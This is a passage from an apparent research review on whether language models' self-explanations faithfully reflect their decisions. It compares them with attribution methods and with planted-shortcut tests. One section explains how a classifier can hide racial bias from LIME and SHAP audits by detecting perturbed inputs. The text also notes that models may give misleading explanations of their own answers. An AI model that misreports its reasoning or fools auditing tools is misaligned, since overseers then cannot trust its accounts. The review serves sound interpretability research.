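| Llama-2-7B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-13B | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Llama-2-13B chat | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Mistral-7B chat | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
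| Falcon-7B | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Falcon-7B chat | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Falcon-40B chat | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

The highest average is only 0.26. The chat version scored higher than its base model in all 20 comparisons for Llama, Mistral and Falcon-7B, but in only two of five for Falcon-40B. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with model size.

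Some of the low scores may reflect poor answers more than poor explanations. On the inference task, the base Llama and Mistral models answered 23% to 33% of questions correctly, no better than the 33% expected from guessing. If a model is guessing, its answer may depend little on the text, leaving little for an explanation to match.

Parcalabescu and Frank also compared CC-SHAP with an earlier test that inserts a word into the question. An explanation fails this test if the new word changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. Of all the tests they tried, this one correlated with CC-SHAP most often, but by my count of their published figures, the correlation was at least 0.1 in only 23 of 55 combinations of model and task.

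Parcalabescu and Frank ran seven of the models three times on the common-sense task. The CC-SHAP scores barely changed, although the models wrote different explanations each time. They count this stability as a strength, because the results of the other tests varied much more. It also suggests that the score depends little on what an explanation says.

### A larger study with LIME and integrated gradients

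CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* replaces the Shapley values with LIME and with a version of integrated gradients, which let it cover more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations. Two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, answered multiple-choice questions and then wrote five explanations of each answer. The table shows the average rank correlation between the word scores for the answer and those for the explanation.

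| Questions | 8B, LIME | 8B, integrated gradients | 3B, LIME | 3B, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (ECQA) | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Easy science (ARC-Easy) | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Hard science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Sentence completion (CODAH) | 0.20 | not reported | 0.19 | 0.45 |

The scores here depend far more on the attribution method than on the model or questions. They also depend on the similarity measure. With integrated gradients, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.02 throughout, while the rank correlations were around 0.4. Under LIME, correct and incorrect answers had nearly identical scores, so a consistent explanation does not indicate that the answer is correct.

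The researchers prefer rank correlation because it separates a model's five explanations more clearly than cosine similarity does. For the 8B model on ECQA with LIME, the worst and best explanations averaged rank correlations of 0.05 and 0.32, compared with cosine similarities of 0.077 and 0.087. But the best and worst of any five noisy measurements will differ, even if the explanations are equally good.

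Another result makes noise a serious possibility. When LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same five explanations, they picked the same best one about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five items would produce the same figures on average. On this evidence, a claim that one explanation is more self-consistent than another holds only for the attribution method used to measure it.

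The researchers then trained the models to prefer their highest-scoring explanations to their lowest-scoring. For the 8B model on ECQA, the average rank correlation under LIME rose from 0.18 to 0.21, with little change in accuracy. The gains extended to other question sets but mostly not to other attribution methods.

The researchers argue that the models weren't exploiting quirks of one method, because cosine similarity improved too, even though they had trained only on rank correlation. However, both measures use the same underlying word scores, so a quirk of LIME could raise both. For the 3B model on ECQA, training also did little to improve explanations of the original model's answers. The rank correlation under LIME rose from 0.225 to only 0.227 for those answers, compared with 0.247 when the trained model explained its own answers.

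### Using the same words and giving the true reason

An explanation can depend on the same input words as the answer and still say something false about them. In the lobster example, the base version of Llama-2-13B wrongly chose "Lobsters live in the ocean" as the sentence that defies common sense. It then explained that lobsters living in the mountains is against common sense, which supports the other answer. "Lobsters" and "mountains" could easily have contributed to both the answer and the explanation.

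The problem is harder to spot when a reason depends on something outside the question. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026), which compares explanations with a model's internal states, uses the example of the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*. The answer is Sweden because the director is Ingmar Bergman, whom the question doesn't name. Suppose a model finds the answer through Bergman but writes that the director was some other Swede. Its answer and its explanation may both depend on "Persona", "director" and "country" to the same degree, so CC-SHAP could be close to 1. The false name gets no score because it isn't in the input.

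A correct statement can be unfaithful too. The model might associate *Persona* directly with Sweden without identifying the director. The explanation "Bergman directed it, and he was Swedish" would then be true of the film but would not describe how the model reached its answer. Bhan and colleagues object more generally that comparing attributions ignores what the model's internal states represent.

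Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency and not faithfulness, but they argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the inputs contribute similarly to it and to the decision. This is doubtful. If a model truthfully writes that it ignored an applicant's age, the word "age" in the application contributes to the explanation but not to the decision, which lowers the score even though the explanation is true. A low score is therefore a reason to examine an explanation more closely, but it doesn't prove the explanation false.

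### Text the model has already written

Since each new token depends on all the text so far, an attribution can also score the model's own earlier words. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". An attribution for "noir" can give high scores to "Le chien est" because those words help to predict what comes next. But "noir" translates "black", so it would be wrong to conclude from these scores that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating scores for text the model has already written as a measure of the prompt's influence.

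A model's own earlier tokens can receive a large share of the attribution. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, as it wrote short answers to 120 questions. The model's earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to tokens that mark the chat format. When Nguyen held the generated text fixed and scored only the prompt, the ranking of prompt tokens by attribution changed. Its rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.63, and on average 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same.

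Nguyen didn't test self-explanations, but an explanation written after the answer has the same structure. In the lobster test, the model first writes that the best answer is sentence (B) and is then asked, "Why did you choose (B)?" When it writes "ocean", it can draw on the question, the two mentions of (B) and its own phrase "marine animals". High scores for the mentions of (B) and "marine animals" wouldn't show that the question had little influence on the explanation, because the question also determined the answer the model is explaining.

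CC-SHAP avoids the simplest form of the fallacy by comparing scores only for the words of the original question. The result still depends on whether the experimenter, after removing a word, keeps the original answer or has the model answer again. Suppose a user's remark, "I think it's A", causes a model to switch from B to A, and the model then defends A without mentioning the remark. If the experimenter removes the remark but keeps answer A, the explanation will probably be about as likely as before. The remark then scores high for the answer and low for the explanation, and the mismatch reveals the omission. If the model instead answers again without the remark, it chooses and defends B. The remark now appears to drive both the answer and the explanation, so the two sets of scores agree even though the explanation never mentioned it.

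Keeping the answer in place is therefore better for this purpose, but it creates a problem with step 3 of CC-SHAP. Some words of an explanation follow almost entirely from the words before them, so the question contributes very little to them. Step 3 scales up these small contributions until they count as much as any others.

In the three-word example, suppose the original contributions to the first word of the explanation were 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, and those to the second were 0, 0.01 and 0.04. The question had ten times as much influence on the first word as on the second, but CC-SHAP weights the two words equally and gives 0.62. Averaging the original contributions before scaling them would give 0.90. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for explanation tokens that receive almost no contribution from the input, and report that such cases are very rare. The check doesn't remove the unequal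 scaling of the remaining tokens, which could matter more in long explanations, where each new word comes after more of the model's own text.

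## Whether attribution methods are accurate enough to serve as the reference

Most agreement studies count disagreement with an attribution method against the self-explanation, which is fair only if the attribution method is itself faithful. Suppose that in each of 100 film reviews a single word decided the model's verdict. If the self-explanation always names that word and the attribution method finds it in 60 reviews, the two agree on 60 reviews. They would also agree on 60 if the accuracies were swapped, so the agreement rate alone can't show which one is wrong.

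An inaccurate reference also limits how much agreement is possible. Let T stand for the true effects of the words, S for the self-explanation and A for the attribution scores. If the errors in S and A are unrelated and the relationships are linear, then

$$r_{SA} = r_{ST}\,r_{TA}$$

If attribution scores correlate with the true scores at 0.5, even a perfect self-explanation will correlate with the attribution scores at only 0.5. Researchers can't normally observe the true scores, but they can roughly estimate this limit by comparing two attribution methods. If the methods are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between them equals the square of each method's correlation with the true scores. A correlation of 0.25 between the methods would therefore mean that each correlates with the true scores at 0.5.

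### How far attribution methods disagree

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For text, they used an LSTM, an older type of network, to sort news sentences by topic. LIME's scores had rank correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods' scores, and KernelSHAP's had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. The plain gradient and gradient times input, two closely related methods, shared 61% of their top 11 words.

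Most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on rank agreement, the share of the top 11 words that hold the same position in both lists. This measure is very strict. If two lists differ only by an extra word at the top of one, no position matches and the score is zero. The rank correlations are a fairer measure.

If the methods were equally accurate and their errors unrelated, correlations of 0.2 to 0.6 between them would mean that each correlates with the truth at about 0.45 to 0.77. Even a perfect self-explanation of this news classifier could then score no higher than that against any of them. These estimates are rough because methods that share an error agree more than their accuracy justifies, and methods that measure different things can disagree even when both are exact. For the second reason, Sarpong and Commey call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed", since the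 answer depends on which mathematical properties the user wants.

An imperfect reference lowers a correlation but doesn't reduce it to zero. General inaccuracy in the gradients therefore isn't enough to explain why Randl and colleagues found no correlation between quoted phrases and gradients on film reviews. Either the gradients or the quotations had almost no relation to the truth on that task, or the format of the quotations hid the relation.

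Krishna and colleagues also tested a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients. But the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other, probably because the first two measure how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the other two also take the feature's value into account. Whether a self-explanation agrees with a gradient-based method could therefore depend on which method the researcher chose.

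Attribution methods disagreed more when there were more features, and at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. Both patterns suggest that they would disagree even more on language models with long prompts, although Krishna and colleagues did not test any. In 86% of responses to a survey, practitioners either resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

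*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models in a way that lets developers control how much attribution methods disagree. This would spare users conflicting explanations, but two methods that agree because of this training could still both be wrong.

### What SHAP and integrated gradients can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular attribution methods can do no better than guessing when used to predict how a model responds to small changes in an input. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. When a model's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, such as income, age and debt,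 a linear method's score for each feature depends only on that feature's function.

To see the problem, suppose a lender's model f scores applicants by income alone, on a scale where the applicant's income is 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution score for income at f(1) − f(0). The table gives points on four possible models. Each model follows straight lines between its points, and the last line continues beyond 1.

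| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution score | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | +1 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | No change |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |

Models A, B and C have the same score for income, but extra income would help the applicant under A, hurt them under B and make no difference under C. Under D, the score is zero even though the output depends on income, so a score near zero doesn't mean that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that made this mistake, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

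The theorem extends this example to models with many features, under two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and to follow simple bent lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

Suppose someone has only the attribution scores and must decide whether the output rises or falls with income. Specificity is the chance of correctly answering "rises", in the worst case among models whose output rises. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering "falls", in the worst case among models whose output falls. For any rule based on a complete and linear method,

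$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both and already reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the scores can beat it.

This is a worst-case result, and real models might rarely look like B or D. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time.

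They also trained networks on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals, and three image datasets. To find each network's true local behaviour, they changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on the images every method performed about as well as guessing.

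Some questions remain answerable. A gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, and all these methods recover a model that really is linear. For larger changes, a researcher can simply make them and run the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, and the researcher wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ. With n random trials, Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that never raises a false alarm and has

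$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of trials needed rises exponentially when several features have to change together. For ten features, a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials.

For language models, the theorem matters most when the input is a record containing numbers. A positive SHAP value for an applicant's income doesn't show that a higher income would help. The bankruptcy and loan study avoided part of this problem by looking at the trend in SHAP values over 250 cases. If a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, the SHAP values for income differ from the income function only by a constant, so the trend across cases shows the function's shape. The trend is less reliable when features interact.

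The theorem as stated doesn't cover word deletion, because a word has only two states, present or deleted, but a similar mismatch can still occur. In "not good film", the Shapley value of "good" was slightly positive, although deleting the word from the full phrase made the output more positive. Researchers who want to know the effect of deleting a word should measure it directly.

### Problems with deletion and sampling

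Direct deletion avoids the theorem, but it can produce text unlike the model's usual input. For example, deleting the last word of the recall title "Chicken salad recalled over salmonella" leaves "Chicken salad recalled over", which lacks the hazard but is also an unfinished sentence. Either difference could cause a change in the output. Replacing "salmonella" with "concerns" removes the hazard and keeps the sentence intact, so comparing the two results would help separate the effects.

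Tabular data has the same problem. If SHAP replaces an applicant's age with one from another record, the model may assess a 22-year-old with 25 years of employment. The SHAP score then partly reflects how the model handles impossible records.

Attribution scores also depend on settings that the researcher chooses, such as the baseline. For model B in the table above, the score for income is +1 with a baseline of 0, but −0.5 with a baseline of 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients generally did worse in their experiments with a baseline of average values than with one of minimum values, and they saw no way to know the right choice in advance.

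Accuracy also depends on whether a method scores single words or groups of words. Suppose a review reads "Great cast, great script" and either "great" is enough for a positive verdict. Deleting one leaves the other, so occlusion gives both a score near zero. Deleting both together may reverse the verdict. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result, that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions when one group of features is correlated. Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues, it also proposes a solution, which is to score groups of features.

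Krishna and colleagues' results for images also suggest that agreement between attribution methods depends on the unit they score. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored larger patches of an image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Because the two pairs also use different methods, the unit may not explain the whole gap.

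The number of samples is a third source of variation. In "not good film", the exact Shapley value of "good" is +0.05. An estimate from four random orders, the number used in the bankruptcy study, has the wrong sign if "good" comes before "not" in fewer than two of them, which happens 31% of the time. With 100 orders, the chance falls to about 7%. Krishna and colleagues used either enough samples for the scores to settle or far more than earlier work recommended, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement they found.

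### The advantage of deletion methods in deletion tests

A deletion test is a biased way to settle these disputes because it favours occlusion, which selects words by almost the same experiment. It can also penalise a self-explanation that is partly right. If the model names only one "great" in "Great cast, great script", the test counts this as a failure because deleting that word doesn't change the verdict.

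Doi and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much this matters. Their redaction test matched the way they had chosen occlusion's words. They also ran a test in which the model replaced the word occlusion had picked with one that pointed to another label. For comparison, the model changed one word of its own choosing. The table shows how often each change altered the label on 1,000 tweets.

| Model | Change to the text | Model's own choice | Occlusion's word |
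|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 7B | Redaction | 12% | 34% |
| Tulu-2 7B | Replacement | 19% | 33% |
| Tulu-2 13B | Redaction | 13% | 30% |
| Tulu-2 13B | Replacement | 34% | 44% |

Occlusion's lead shrank but didn't disappear when the test no longer matched how occlusion had chosen the word. So its advantage on the redaction test probably came partly from this match and partly from finding words that mattered. The comparison is imperfect because a model's own replacement can fail if the new word is a poor choice, even when the model replaced the right word.

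### Checks with randomised models

Another approach is to check whether an attribution method depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the scores. If the scores explain what the network has learned, they should change when those weights are replaced.

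A second check compared the explanations from two networks, one trained on correctly labelled images and the other trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels.

Plain gradients passed both checks. The highlights from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, barely changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. People could find such highlights convincing because a bird's outline shows where the bird is.

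When the model's weights were randomized, the signs of the scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input almost immediately became unrelated to the originals, but the sizes still followed the shape of the bird in the image. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's structure can dominate the result, especially when most of an image is black. A study that ignores signs could therefore find stable scores that contain little information about the model.

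*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes these checks depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well. Passing on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method would pass on another. Neither study tested language models.

A similar question is whether self-explanations reflect what a model has learned. A model with random weights can't write an explanation, so the test would need a model trained on shuffled labels. If that model justified its memorised labels by quoting the same phrases as an ordinary model, those phrases would reveal little about what either model had learned.

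### A biased model that misleads LIME and SHAP

The difference between real and altered inputs also gives a dishonest developer something to exploit. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminated on every real case but looked harmless to both methods. Each one combined three parts: a biased classifier f, a harmless classifier ψ, and a detector that guessed whether an input was real or altered. The combined classifier was

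$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

LIME and SHAP learn about a model mainly from altered records, so they mostly describe ψ.

On COMPAS, f used only the defendant's race, while ψ used an invented feature unrelated to race. For one defendant, the attack changed LIME's score for race from −0.42 to 0 and its score for the invented feature from 0 to 0.42. After the attack, LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set. SHAP was harder to mislead: the attack removed race from first place for 84% of defendants when ψ used one invented feature, and for 67% when it used two.

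The attack on LIME worked well once the detector's F1 score passed 0.8. The attack on SHAP began to have an effect at about 0.45, but hiding the bias completely required a very accurate detector. The version that targeted SHAP also made more mistakes on real records, matching the biased classifier on 75% to 91% of them across the three datasets.

An ordinary language model has no such detector, but it may still react differently to broken text, which would distort the scores in the same way even though nobody intended it. The classifier in the attack still discriminates on real records, so an auditor can detect the discrimination by comparing its decisions for real defendants who differ in race but are otherwise similar.

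### Newer methods from 2026

Recent methods aim to suit language models better. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from the objection that most gradient methods explain the score of one output token, although the model produces probabilities for its whole vocabulary. They measure how much a small change in an input token can move the model's final internal vector y in a chosen direction v:

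$$\text{Influence}_t = \left\lVert v^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert$$

The Fisher Scope sets v to the direction that most changes the full set of probabilities, and the Temperature Scope sets it to the direction that makes the model more or less confident. Each needs only one backward pass.

Liu and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on predicting the last word of a passage and on translating from German to English. They replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the fall in the log probability of the correct next token. One of their methods significantly outperformed both integrated gradients and gradient times input in 10 of the 12 model-task combinations. Integrated gradients did better in another, and the result for the last was inconclusive.

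The improvement over the better of the two older methods was at most about 12%, and often much less. Liu and colleagues also picked their best method for each combination from the same results they used for the comparison, which favours their methods. They didn't compare their methods with occlusion, LIME or SHAP. The scores are never negative, so they can't be used to check a claim that a feature pushed a decision in a particular direction.

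Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, address the weakness of gradients on curves that have flattened out. HETA adds a measure of curvature, S, and the change in the output probabilities when a token is masked, I:

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

M is an estimate of how much information can flow from token i to the output through the attention layers, and β and γ set the weight of the other two parts.

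For one evaluation, Pramanik and colleagues joined a story passage to a scientific passage that contained the answer to a question. They scored each method by how much attribution it gave to the words that supported the answer, minus how much it gave to the story. Across four models, HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10, and the next best method scored between 3.35 and 3.78.

These figures are hard to interpret. The paper says the scores for each paragraph add up to 1, and HETA's scores are never negative, so the measure as defined can't exceed 1. The table describes the labels as human annotations, whereas the text says GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking produced them. Even perfect labels would mark only where the answer is, not which words the model used. HETA's masking component would also give it an advantage on a deletion test. A stronger test of either new method would be to plant a known cause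 and check whether the method finds it.

### Self-reports and interventions

The weaknesses of attribution methods don't make self-explanations reliable. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's statements about its output aren't really explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the mechanical process behind the prediction. Sarkar proposes calling them "exoplanations" to stress that they come from outside that process, and sees their value in encouraging critical thinking rather than in helping people understand the model.

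LIME and SHAP compute their scores by running the model, and these scores describe its behaviour rather than its mechanism. Two models that give identical outputs for every input get identical LIME scores, even if they work differently inside. For many audits, a description of behaviour is enough.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also doubt that self-explanations are faithful. Following Sarkar, they argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about that process. They add that asking for an explanation can change the decision, and that a model may write a coherent but misleading account because it flatters the user, invents facts or has a bias.

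The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because a transformer writing an explanation can still draw on internal values that it computed while reading the input and choosing the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether it uses those values to report accurately.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that tests which alter the input are unsuitable for self-explanations, so they reject the usual way of confirming their doubts. They give three main reasons:

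- Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer may not come from the alteration.
- They are sensitive to trivial edits. Removing a comma can change the answer.
- They may ignore the input and rely on what they learned in training, as when a model still reports a sentiment after every emotional word has gone. Unnatural text may also make them refuse to answer, and synthetic text may contain patterns that they can exploit.

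The first two are reasons for better controls. A researcher can run the original prompt several times to see how often the answer changes by itself, and can delete random words to see how often any edit changes it. Fayyaz and colleagues used the second control. In medical biographies, masking the words the model had named changed more labels than masking random words for all three of their original models, so instability alone doesn't explain the results.

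The third reason partly supports the tests. If a model's explanation attributes its answer to certain words, but removing them doesn't change the answer, the model may have relied on its training instead. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this can count as evidence of an unfaithful explanation. Redundancy is the more serious problem, because the model may have relied on a word whose removal doesn't change the answer, as with the two uses of "great".

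Their solution is to judge self-explanations mainly by whether they help people make decisions and act. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs some test of faithfulness.

The best defence of attribution methods is that even a crude intervention produces evidence that depends on the model's behaviour. Suppose deleting a word changes the verdict 40% of the time when the model relied on that word and 10% of the time when it didn't. A changed verdict then quadruples the odds that the model relied on the word. Now suppose the word is such an obvious choice that the model names it in its explanation 70% of the time when it relied on the word and 60% of the time when it didn't. Naming the word then multiplies the odds by less than 1.2.

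These figures are invented, and a self-explanation with a good record of accuracy would be stronger evidence. But researchers can establish that record only by checking self-explanations against another kind of evidence. They can also test an intervention for errors by repeating it with a different replacement, baseline or unit, whereas asking the model again may only produce the same plausible account.

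This defence works best for simple interventions whose results researchers report directly, such as how often a label changes. It is weaker for SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores average over many artificial inputs and may not measure what the researcher wants to know. The low label-change rates for words that Tulu-2 named are therefore better evidence of unfaithfulness than the poor match between stated feature effects and SHAP directions. The choice of reference matters even more when developers train models to imitate it, as Doi and colleagues did in December 2025, because the models can learn its errors.

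## Planted shortcuts as a known answer

When a self-explanation and an attribution score disagree, researchers usually don't know what caused the model's decision. They can supply a known cause by tying a cue to a label and confirming that the model follows the cue. They then check whether each explanation identifies it.

Researchers have mostly used planted shortcuts to test the two kinds of explanation separately. To test attribution methods, they train small classifiers on texts with an inserted token that reveals the label. To test self-explanations, they put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Huang and colleagues describe the first design as an existing evaluation but relied on deletion tests in their own study. No published study appears to have trained a shortcut into a language model and then scored its self-explanations and several attribution methods on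 the same inputs. The closest comparison uses text planted in a long prompt.

### Planting a shortcut and checking that it works

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out the standard protocol, which they published in final form in 2022. They used three kinds of shortcut, built from special tokens that never occur in the original texts:

- **Single token:** #0 anywhere in the text means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
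- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 gives the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The last two imitate shortcuts that classifiers learn from real data. Sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews learn to ignore most of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" indicates the sentiment only when it appears with the other words of the rating in the right order.

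Bastings and colleagues made each synthetic example by choosing a real text and a label at random, inserting the matching tokens at random positions, and giving the text the chosen label. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model couldn't treat every text with a special token as a separate kind of input.

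They trained two copies of each model, one on the mixed data and one on the original data, and tested both on texts that all contained the shortcut. The copies trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on every test set, and the others scored 50%. Since the labels in these texts were random, the rest of the text couldn't help, so a score near 100% shows that the model follows the shortcut. The shortcut lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points.

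The models were an LSTM and BERT, an early transformer. The datasets were SST-2 (film reviews of about 20 tokens), IMDB (reviews about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

The main measure is precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that an attribution method puts at the top of its ranking. If the shortcut S(x) has k tokens and D is the set of test texts, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap S(x)\,|}{k}$$

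A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking a reader has to go to find every shortcut token. It distinguishes methods that narrowly miss a token from those that rank it much too low.

### Which attribution methods found the shortcut

The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets. Gradient length is the L2 norm of a token's gradient vector, and gradient mean is the average of the vector's components. For integrated gradients and LIME, the table shows one of the stronger settings for each model.

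| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
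| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

On BERT, the simplest method, gradient length, worked best and found nearly every shortcut. Gradient times input ranked the token in single-token shortcuts first in only 29% of SST-2 reviews. Chance would give about 5%, but the experimenters had verified that BERT's decision depended on that token. On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single token every time, while gradient length struggled with two-token shortcuts.

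Small choices in how a method was applied mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradients instead of taking their length cut precision from 0.99 to 0.41 for the single-token shortcut, probably because positive and negative components cancel out. On the toxicity data, a reader using the averaged gradients would have found the token 48 places down the ranking on average, instead of first. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why another team, which averaged gradients, had found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

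For integrated gradients on BERT, changing the baseline from a zero vector to the mask token raised precision on the single-token shortcut in SST-2 from 0.29 to 0.71. Using ten times as many steps made almost no difference. LIME improved when the number of altered texts rose from 100 to 1,000, but improved little more at 3,000. Deleting words to make those texts gave worse results on average than replacing them with a placeholder.

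These results come from a single training run per model, and neither model is a modern language model. They are still relevant to the comparisons with small open-weight models. Randl and colleagues found no correlation between quoted phrases and gradient times input on film reviews, but gradient times input is the method that missed most of the planted tokens in BERT. Fayyaz and colleagues also used saliency, which relies on the gradient's size and is closer to the method that worked. Their finding that gradient methods often beat the words the model named is therefore more credible, provided that results from BERT carry over to Llama and Mistral. However, the gradient's size is always positive, so it doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

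*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) tested SHAP on BERT with shortcuts planted in Yelp reviews. Across 100 reviews, the planted tokens had much larger SHAP values than other tokens, and the values pointed towards the ratings that the tokens had accompanied in training. When the researchers weakened the link between token and rating, the values shrank. SHAP therefore tracked both the presence and the strength of the shortcut, at least on average.

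### Shortcuts the investigator does not suspect

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but a developer who doesn't must notice from the ranking alone that a token near the top shouldn't be there. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this problem in image classifiers, and the title of their 2022 paper states their conclusion: *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*.

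A token such as #1 would look odd in any list of important words, but natural shortcuts rarely stand out like that. In one review, Bastings and colleagues found that the name "eastwood" had the highest score of any token by gradient length, the lowest by LIME and gradient times input, and a middling one by integrated gradients. A person would probably never look at the name unless they already suspected that BERT associated certain names with good reviews, and even then they wouldn't know whether this example supported the suspicion.

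Some shortcuts also don't depend on particular words. A classifier might rely on how many words two sentences share, or on a grammatical construction at a certain position. An attribution method could give every word involved a high score, and the reader still might not work out the rule. A self-explanation could instead state the rule in a sentence, if the model had access to it.

### Planted text in a long prompt

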